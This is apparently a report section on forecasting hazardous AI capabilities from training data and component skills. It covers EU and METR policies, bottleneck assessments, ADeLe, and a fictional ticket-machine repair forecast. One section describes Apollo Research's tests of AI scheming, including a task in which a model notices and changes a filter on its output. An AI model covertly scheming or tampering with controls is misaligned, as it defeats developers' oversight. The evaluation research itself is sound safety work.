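METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* treats the absence of specialized training data as limited evidence of safety. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. These developers can treat a model as safe from catastrophic misuse, without intensive testing, if it meets three conditions. The model must score below the leading models of early 2024 on general tests. It must score well below both those models and human experts on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It must also be "not specially trained on chemical or biological data."

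The data condition allows a model to have been trained on a great deal of biology, because the template compares it with a typical large language model, which has been, and sets no maximum count. The template's example of special training is biological sequence data, such as genetic code. A model trained on sequences might help someone design a molecule and still fail a biology exam in English, so the condition probably covers a danger that the exams would not detect.

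Training on specialized data is enough to trigger closer testing, but no model is exempt just because it lacked such data. This fits the experimental evidence. A large amount of specialized text is a good reason to expect specialized knowledge, but a model trained without it may still have learned most of the component skills from other data.

If a model fails any of the three conditions, the template relies on behavioral tests. The developer has to find tasks that anyone with the hazardous ability could do, then show that the model can't do them even when the developer tries hard to get it to, which may include further training and the best available tools.

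### What European developers record about their data

Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, developers provide information about training data, but in much less detail than a frequency forecast needs. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers to gather background information on each serious risk. It suggests reviewing the training data as one method, but its example is looking for signs of tampering. It also lists data filtering as a possible safeguard, but its example is removing data that might teach a model bad tendencies, such as misreporting its own reasoning, rather than data containing hazardous knowledge.

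Before release, developers send the EU's AI Office a report with a high-level description of the model's training data and how it differs from the data used for their other models. A developer could probably meet this requirement by describing a mixture of web text, code and licensed books, without estimating how many documents on hazardous biology remained after filtering.

Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, developers keep documentation on each model and, on request, give the AI Office that documentation and any additional information it needs for its legal tasks. The recipients must keep trade secrets confidential, so outside researchers would not normally see this information.

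The public gets a separate summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this summary should make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. But while copyright holders mainly need to know whether a developer used a particular website or book, safety evaluators need to know what hazardous material the training data contained and how much of it the developer removed.

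The safety chapter gives selected outside evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. This list doesn't include the training data, so outsiders are much better placed to test a model's component skills than to audit its data.

### Bottlenecks and simulated threats

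On the composition view, an evaluator breaks a threat into components, tests the model on each, and then tests the combined task if possible. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include leading AI companies, describes how developers do this.

In a *bottleneck assessment*, experts work out how an attack might unfold and which steps stop most people from carrying it out. Evaluators then test whether the model could get someone past those steps. For example, if novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can guide them through laboratory procedures. When an important bottleneck would remain even if everyone had the model, the developer can treat the risk as low.

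This reasoning uses the most reliable rule for combining components: a task can't succeed more often than its weakest necessary part. Failure on one necessary part is enough to rule out the whole task, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how well the model combines the parts. However, a model that passes every component test may still be unable to do the whole task.

A bottleneck assessment can give false reassurance if the failed step isn't necessary. The Forum's example is a model that can't come up with new biological threats but might help an attacker in other ways that nobody tested. The missing step may also come from elsewhere, such as a tool released later or a second model. Suppose one model succeeds at planning 90% of the time and at execution 5% of the time, while another has the reverse success rates. If errors are independent, each model alone completes the task 4.5% of the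 time. Using the first for planning and the second for execution raises the success rate to 81%.

Developers try to avoid underestimating a model by testing versions that rarely refuse requests, sometimes with extra training in the hazardous skill. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests leaving a margin for future improvements in technique, or treating results as valid only for a limited time. It is harder to set the pass mark. Some developers conclude that a bottleneck remains if novices with the model do much worse than experts. That conclusion depends on the assumption that people well below expert level can't cause unacceptable harm.

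A *threat simulation* tests a large part of the joined task directly. Evaluators might ask two groups of novices to carry out a harmless version of a biological procedure, give only one group the model, and compare their success rates. In cybersecurity, they might have a model find and exploit unknown flaws in a test system without human help. Evaluators don't have to identify the bottlenecks correctly or calculate how component scores combine to run these tests.

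Trials that compare novices with and without a model are much more expensive, partly because measuring rare successes takes many participants. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. The Forum suggests that developers run such studies periodically to assess the general risk from AI, because repeating them for every new model may not be feasible.

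Threat simulations can overstate or understate the danger. Success in a simulation may overstate it because the organizers provide a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. A negative result may only mean that the trial was too small or that a slightly different task would have gone better.

Harmless stand-ins can mislead evaluators when they are more common in the training data than the dangerous tasks they represent. A procedure for a common laboratory organism may appear in thousands of papers, while its dangerous counterpart appears in very few. If the developer has also filtered out the dangerous papers, the model may do well on the stand-in and badly on the real task. An evaluator could judge how far to trust the stand-in by comparing the number of training documents about each, even if the audit were too rough to establish on its own whether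 the model can do the real task.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels," describes every task in terms of the same components, whereas bottleneck assessments require experts to break down each threat separately. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

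GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it would succeed about half the time.

A small reasoning model from DeepSeek, for example, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test whose typical questions have demand levels of only 2 and 1 in those skills. It scored 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demand levels of around 4 and 5.

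An earlier version of the paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrates prediction with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2. As in a bottleneck assessment, the model is expected to fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is only 2 and the task demands 4. For their actual predictions, the researchers trained a statistical program for each language model to turn a question's demand ratings into a probability of success, so the program could learn how demands interact.

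They measured accuracy with the *AUROC*, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more capable ones.

| Questions | AUROC | Typical error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the program | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
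| From tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From whole tests left out of its training | 0.75 | 4 points |

On an unfamiliar test, the program would therefore rank a failure above a success about a quarter of the time. It still did better than a language model trained to make predictions from the text of the questions. That model matched the program on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new tests. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.852.

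ADeLe is the best evidence that component scores can predict success on tasks nobody has tried. It also includes a version of the frequency view, a scale for how unusual a question is, which allows for the possibility that a model saw something similar in training. GPT-4o assigns these ratings from the question alone. For a model with public training data, researchers could replace the ratings with counts from that data and check whether the predictions improve.

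Performance on dangerous tasks is harder to predict than performance on the tasks in the study. Dangerous tasks may demand more than level 5, where the researchers had few good questions, and they often require many steps and tools, while most of the study's questions needed only a written answer. The predictions also got worse on new tests, mainly for reasoning models, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. In their supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) leave demands specific to safety for future work.

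Component tests have a problem too, because they may measure a different skill from the one an evaluator wants to check. According to the ratings, each of the 20 tests missed part of what its designers intended to measure, measured something else as well, or did both. A test of medical calculation, for instance, mostly measured whether models could find the relevant details in a long text.

### Precursor tests that gave poor warning

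Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behavior, including *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. In May 2024, Apollo designed "precursor" tests of two skills it considered necessary for scheming. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets of tests to check whether the first had predicted this dangerous ability.

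The first precursor skill is reasoning about oneself. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbles that word whenever the model writes it. The model must notice the filter and change its settings. The second skill is keeping track of what other people know. In one task, a model orders supplies for a gender reveal party and has to delete messages that would spoil the surprise for the parents.

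Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test. Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with more hints in the easier ones. If the precursors worked as an early warning, a model that did badly on them should not have done well at scheming.

The researchers tried 100 pairs of cutoffs at each level of difficulty. With many pairs, a model passed the scheming cutoff without passing the precursor cutoff, so the precursor tests would have given no warning. The cutoffs that rarely missed were often too lenient to be useful. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions worked best, while the hard versions were uninformative or misleading.

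Apollo also compared both sets of tests with a measure of the models' general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for scheming, and only the first was statistically significant. Based on the squares of these correlations, general capability accounts for about 67% of the variation in the precursor scores and about 17% of the variation in the scheming scores, so other factors had a large effect on the scheming scores.

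Poor tests of component skills should produce different errors from a model's weak ability to combine those skills. If scheming requires self-reasoning, a model can't scheme more reliably than it reasons about itself. A weak ability to combine skills therefore can't explain why a model scores low on the component skills and high on scheming. Either the component test measured the skill badly, or the scheming test didn't require that skill or supplied it through hints.

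Apollo's explanation is that the hard precursor tests were badly designed. They usually depended on one unexpected insight, such as realizing that something is altering the model's output, and even very capable models often scored zero. Hints may also have contributed, because the easier scheming tests included instructions to compare the model's goals with its developers' goals, which left less of the self-reasoning to the model.

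In the opposite error, a model does well on the precursors but doesn't scheme. It may be weak at joining them, or it may be able to scheme but not do it. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests partly measured propensity as well as ability. Researchers have since begun to measure propensities separately, as in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

The missed warnings are therefore stronger evidence against these precursor tests than against predicting performance on a task from its component skills. To find out whether the models also had trouble combining those skills, evaluators would have to score each step within the scheming task and see where the models failed, as ExploitBench does for cyberattacks.

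Apollo Research describes its analysis as less rigorous than a full paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions. It advises measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. ADeLe's better results are consistent with this advice, because its program learned from thousands of examples how component scores relate to success. Apollo had only a handful of tests and had to guess the relationship in advance, as evaluators of a new threat usually must.

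### Biology and cybersecurity in practice

Developers publish their safety tests in documents called *system cards*. The Frontier Model Forum takes examples from two 2025 cards. OpenAI's card for Deep Research, a research assistant, included questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and compared the answers with those of medical professionals. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included questions about biological weapons and hacking puzzles called "capture the flag", in which a model must break into a small practice system. The next table compares these tests with more realistic ones, including several from 2026.

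| Subject | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects | Knowledge |
| Biology | Troubleshooting an experiment on paper | Knowledge and one component skill |
| Biology | Novices in a laboratory, with and without a model | A harmless version of the joined task |
| Cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag exercises | Separate skills, or a short chain of them |
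| Cybersecurity | Attacks on real software in an isolated copy | The joined technical task |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on practice networks | Several joined stages |

By 2026, developers could base cybersecurity decisions on tasks that combine component skills, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators can safely run complete attacks on isolated computers.

Biology evaluators have to rely on knowledge questions, tests of component skills and harmless stand-ins, because they can't build a weapon to find out whether a model would help. They then have to judge how the abilities they measure would combine. Laboratory trials come closest to the full task but are slow, so newer models may have replaced the tested ones by the time the results come out.

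The contents of the training data play little part in these judgments. All three methods the Forum describes depend on what the model can do. The third compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model that the developer has judged safe. Training data come up mainly because developers need to check whether they contain the test questions. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss-120b but still tested what the model could do. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software, but it did not treat the model as safer for that reason.

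Cybersecurity evaluators gain little from auditing training data, because they can test the attack itself. An audit could add more in biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts and nobody can safely test the whole task. A developer could report how many hazardous documents it found, how many it removed, and how many it estimates it missed, based on a random sample. Evaluators could then check whether a low score on a knowledge test reflects missing knowledge or a model performing below its ability.

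### When to test again

The two views differ on which changes to a model call for new tests. On the strict frequency view, an evaluator should retest when the developer adds hazardous text to the training data or gives the model a tool that can find such text. Extra training on harmless mathematics or programming shouldn't matter. On the composition view, that extra training is a good reason to retest, because practice in combining harmless skills may also help the model combine the components of a dangerous task. Longer reasoning and better surrounding software can also help it do this.

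The experiments with string functions support the composition view. Practice on pairs of functions helped the model solve longer problems, even though it taught the model nothing new about the functions in the test. A developer who skips retesting because the new data contains nothing hazardous could miss a similar gain in a dangerous ability.

Retesting everything after each change would be expensive. A developer could instead keep a set of harmless tasks that combine several skills, and run it after each round of training or whenever the model gets a new tool. A clear rise in scores on these tasks would be a reason to repeat the full tests, especially if scores on the individual skills had not risen similarly.

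Existing policies cover changes in a model's abilities that occur without new pretraining. METR's template calls for a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the *effective compute* (computation adjusted for more efficient methods) of the last model evaluated. It also requires a full evaluation at least every six months, to catch improvements made after pretraining. The European Commission has developers update their risk reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. A developer that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

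A larger model may also need a new data audit, even if its training data have the same mix of topics. Four times the computation is enough to double both the size of a model and the amount of training text. If the trend that Gu and colleagues measured for invented biographies held, the larger model could learn facts about 2.2 times rarer (2^1.152) than the smaller model could.

Under the European code, developers should leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because they can't test every tool or method that users will later add. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Apollo's comparison provides some evidence about that accuracy, and it suggests that developers who rely on precursor tests should leave a wide margin.

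## A worked forecast using frequencies and combinations

A railway museum wants to restart a ticket-printing machine from the 1950s. The maker closed decades ago, and nobody has published a complete repair plan. An evaluator has to forecast whether a language model could write one that works. This example is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative.

A working plan has four parts:

| Part | What the plan must do | Related training documents (illustrative) | Success rate alone (illustrative) |
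|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Find the worn part from the symptoms | 300,000 | 0.9 |
| Gear | Design a replacement that a workshop can make | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| Oil | Choose a substitute for a discontinued oil | 6,000 | 0.8 |
| Settings | State the spring tensions from the maker's manual | 40 | 0.6 |

On the strict frequency view, only the number of complete plans in the training data matters, and the search found none. The forecast is therefore near zero, say 1% to allow for a plan the search missed. Letting the model try again would barely change this forecast.

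On the composition view, the evaluator multiplies the success rates of the parts and then applies the rule for repeated attempts:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.39

1 − (1 − 0.39)^10 ≈ 0.99.

The model would write a working plan in about 39% of attempts, and a set of ten attempts would include at least one working plan about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, that a model with four good parts can always join them, that attempts are independent, and that the museum can recognize a working plan.

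Treating the parts as independent is a large assumption. With the same four success rates, the chance that one attempt succeeds could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how often the parts fail together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs that could be correlated grows from six with four parts to 45 with ten.

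### Taking away the manual

Suppose the developer filters out the manual and every document that quotes it, and the model's success rate on the settings falls from 0.6 to 0.02. The success rate for a whole plan falls to about 1.3% in one attempt and 12% in ten, although nearly all the other documents are still in the training data. The filter works because the settings are arbitrary facts that few documents contain, whereas removing 40 documents about gears would have made almost no difference.

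Now the museum finds a copy of the manual and puts it in the prompt. Filtered models in the biology experiments could still use information supplied in the prompt. If the manual brings the success rate on the settings back to 0.6, the forecast returns to 39% and 99%, so the filter protects only against users who can't find the manual. The settings rate could go higher, because reading a number from a page is easier than recalling it. At 0.95, a single attempt would succeed 62% of the time.

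### Ten attempts that fail for the same reason

The 99% assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that the model knows the settings and a 40% chance that it doesn't, while its errors on the other parts vary between attempts. One attempt still succeeds 39% of the time. But if the model doesn't know the settings, all ten attempts fail, so the chance of at least one success is only 60%. For the filtered model, this chance falls from 12% to 2%.

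Real models can fall far short of the forecast that assumes independent attempts. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gpt-oss-120b solved both math problems in a pair 19.6% of the time in one attempt. If every pair had that success rate and attempts were independent, eight attempts would solve 83% of the pairs. The model solved 36.8% in eight attempts and only 38.4% in 128. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different text-generation settings for single attempts, but that difference is unlikely to explain why another 120 attempts added so little.

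Between fully independent attempts and the all-or-nothing case, a forecaster can assume that success rates vary from task to task. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe these rates with a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

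1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

With a = 0.389 and b = 0.611, the average is still 39%, but success rates vary widely between tasks, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 72% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues fit the curve to the number of successes on each task and predicted results for large numbers of attempts more accurately than earlier methods did.

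Their method assumes that the chance of success on a task stays fixed, so it doesn't cover attempts that build on earlier ones. If the museum reports that the new gear jams, the model may correct its design. But leaving old mistakes in the conversation can make later steps worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reduced this effect by deleting the history. An evaluator should therefore test both fresh attempts and attempts with feedback.

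### Parts that don't fit together

A model might design a good gear and choose an otherwise good oil that damages the gear's material. Suppose the model combines the four parts correctly only half the time, even when each would be right on its own. The forecast chance of succeeding at least once then falls to 19% with one attempt and 88% with ten.

A joining rate of one half is plausible for some models. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 language models on questions that combine common sense with arithmetic, such as how many square meters of floor to mop in a home with a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom. The median model could do both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases but answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly, which implies a joining rate of about 56%. The gap almost disappeared in two older tests where both steps were of the same kind.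 A repair plan mixes several kinds of step, so the lower rate may be the better guide.

Models that reason before answering can do better. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), GPT-4o failed on 49% of the combined problems whose parts it could solve, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, failed on 18%.

More recent results show that the joining rate depends heavily on the task. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) built programming tasks by linking existing problems. The table shows the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on three linked problems, divided by the rate that the product rule predicts.

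| Task | One problem | Three linked problems | Product rule | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in shared files | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Completing proofs that code is correct | 94% | 35% | 83% | 0.42 |
| Judging whether two programs are equivalent | 98.8% | 89.3% | 96% | 0.93 |
| Judging how running time grows | 68.8% | 57.5% | 33% | 1.8 |

The last ratio is above 1 partly because the model gives one answer for the whole linked program instead of three, so a mistake about one piece doesn't always matter. Linked proofs are a closer match for the repair plan because each piece has to support the next. An evaluator who used a joining rate from the wrong kind of task could be off by a factor of four.

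### Plans that nobody can check

If the museum can run the machine after each attempt, one working plan among ten is enough. If it has to choose a plan without testing any, ten attempts are no better than one, and its chance of choosing a working plan is 39%, or 1.3% with the filtered model.

Choosing the most common answer helps only if working plans agree more often than faulty ones do. *Large Language Monkeys* found many math problems on which correct solutions were rare among a model's attempts, and a vote can miss those rare solutions. The filtered model might repeatedly give the spring tensions of a better-known machine, in which case a vote would favor the wrong settings.

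An imperfect check falls between these cases. Suppose a mechanic reads each plan and approves 90% of the working ones and 30% of the faulty ones. The first approved plan will work about 66% of the time, however many plans the museum requests. For the filtered model, the figure is about 4%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit in programming, where wrong programs sometimes passed the available tests. When they counted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A faulty plan could also do harm at the museum by breaking the machine's last original gear.

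Extra attempts would help more if the museum could check each part separately. With three attempts at the whole plan, the unfiltered model succeeds 77% of the time, because all four parts have to be right in the same attempt. If the museum can keep each part that works and retry only the others, the model gets the whole plan right 93% of the time with up to three attempts at each part.

### Which inputs matter most

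| Assumption changed (all numbers illustrative) | Success in one attempt | Working plan after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% |
| Manual filtered out | 1.3% | 12% |
| Manual filtered out, then supplied | 39% | 99% |
| Model either knows the settings or doesn't | 39% | 60% |
| Joining works half the time | 19% | 88% |
| No way to recognize a working plan | 39% | 39% |

For a single attempt, halving any part's success rate halves the result, so the most important parts are those whose rates could change most. Perfect diagnosis would raise the forecast only from 39% to 43%, while perfect recall of the settings would raise it to 65%. Filtering can cut it to 1.3%. For ten attempts with the unfiltered model, correlated failures and the lack of a check affect the forecast more than any plausible error in the rate for diagnosis, gear or oil.

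The choice of steps in a forecast can matter as much as the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting an outcome into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows which are critical, but can leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, the museum's mechanic might find the right spring tensions by turning a screw until the tickets print clearly. The mechanic would then not need the settings, and even the filtered model's plans would work 65% of the time. Bottleneck assessments can also give false reassurance by leaving out such routes.

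### Measuring the inputs

Before training, the evaluator has only document counts. Just 40 documents contain the settings, so the settings are the part that the model is least likely to learn and that a filter is most likely to remove. The 0.6 and the 0.02 can only come from tests of the trained model.

Low success rates take many tests to measure accurately. If the filtered model answers two of 100 questions about settings correctly, its true rate is plausibly between 0.6% and 7%, which gives it a 4% to 37% chance of a working plan in ten independent attempts. With 20 correct answers out of 1,000, the range for that chance narrows to 8% to 18%.

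To measure the joining rate, the evaluator needs joined tasks and separate tests of their parts. The repair plan is harmless, so the museum can try it. For a dangerous task, the evaluator would need harmless analogues with a similar mix of parts. Alazraki and colleagues wrote a separate question for each step, and included the correct answer to the common-sense step in the arithmetic question so that a mistake on the first wouldn't affect the second. Fang and colleagues kept a linked task only if every problem in it was still unsolved and a known solution passed the final check. They also counted the bug-fixing failures in which the model had fixed every bug when tested on each separately. These made up 39% of failures for Kimi-K3 but only 8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly failed on the individual bugs.

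Running each analogue several times shows whether failures repeat. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) used ten attempts at each of 1,400 questions to estimate how success rates vary, then tested its predictions on 1,387 other questions.

The evaluator should also run the analogues with and without the tools that users will have, such as a search engine that might find the manual. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with a simple set of tools. The best public setup with the same model scored 62.2%. A difference that large could matter more than a careful estimate of any one part.

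### Recording a forecast that others can score

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are more useful for improving a risk model because they are easier to prove wrong. "The model may significantly help with repairs" is a poor forecast because almost any result would fit it. Pimpale and colleagues gave the necessary detail in February 2025, when they forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation.

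For the museum, suppose the evaluator expects joining to work half the time and can't tell whether the model's errors on the settings will repeat. The chance of success in ten attempts is 88% if they vary between attempts and 59% if the model either knows the settings or doesn't. Giving the two cases equal weight yields 74%. The evaluator could record:

| Item | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Probability | 74% |
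| Test | At least one of ten plans gets the machine to print 100 legible tickets in a row, with a mechanic following each plan exactly |
| Elicitation | A named version of the unfiltered model, two weeks of work on the prompt, no web search and no manual |
| Date | Forecast recorded on January 15, 2027, and test completed by June 30, 2027 |

Each level of elicitation needs its own forecast. The same method gives the filtered model a probability of about 4% without the manual. Adding the manual raises it to 88% if the success rate on the settings returns to 0.6 and reading errors vary between attempts.

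Once the result is known, the evaluator can calculate a *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If a plan works, the 74% forecast scores 0.07 and the frequency view's 1% scores 0.98. If every plan fails, they score 0.55 and almost zero, respectively. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25 either way, which is a useful minimum standard. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), AI forecasters did worse on average than a constant 50% on about a quarter of the questions.

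The result from one machine is weak evidence about the forecast, because a machine with a sound 74% forecast will still fail about a quarter of the time. Across 40 machines with similar forecasts, about 30 should work. If only 12 do, the evaluator can test the recorded success rates, joining rate and assumption about repeated attempts to find out which was wrong.
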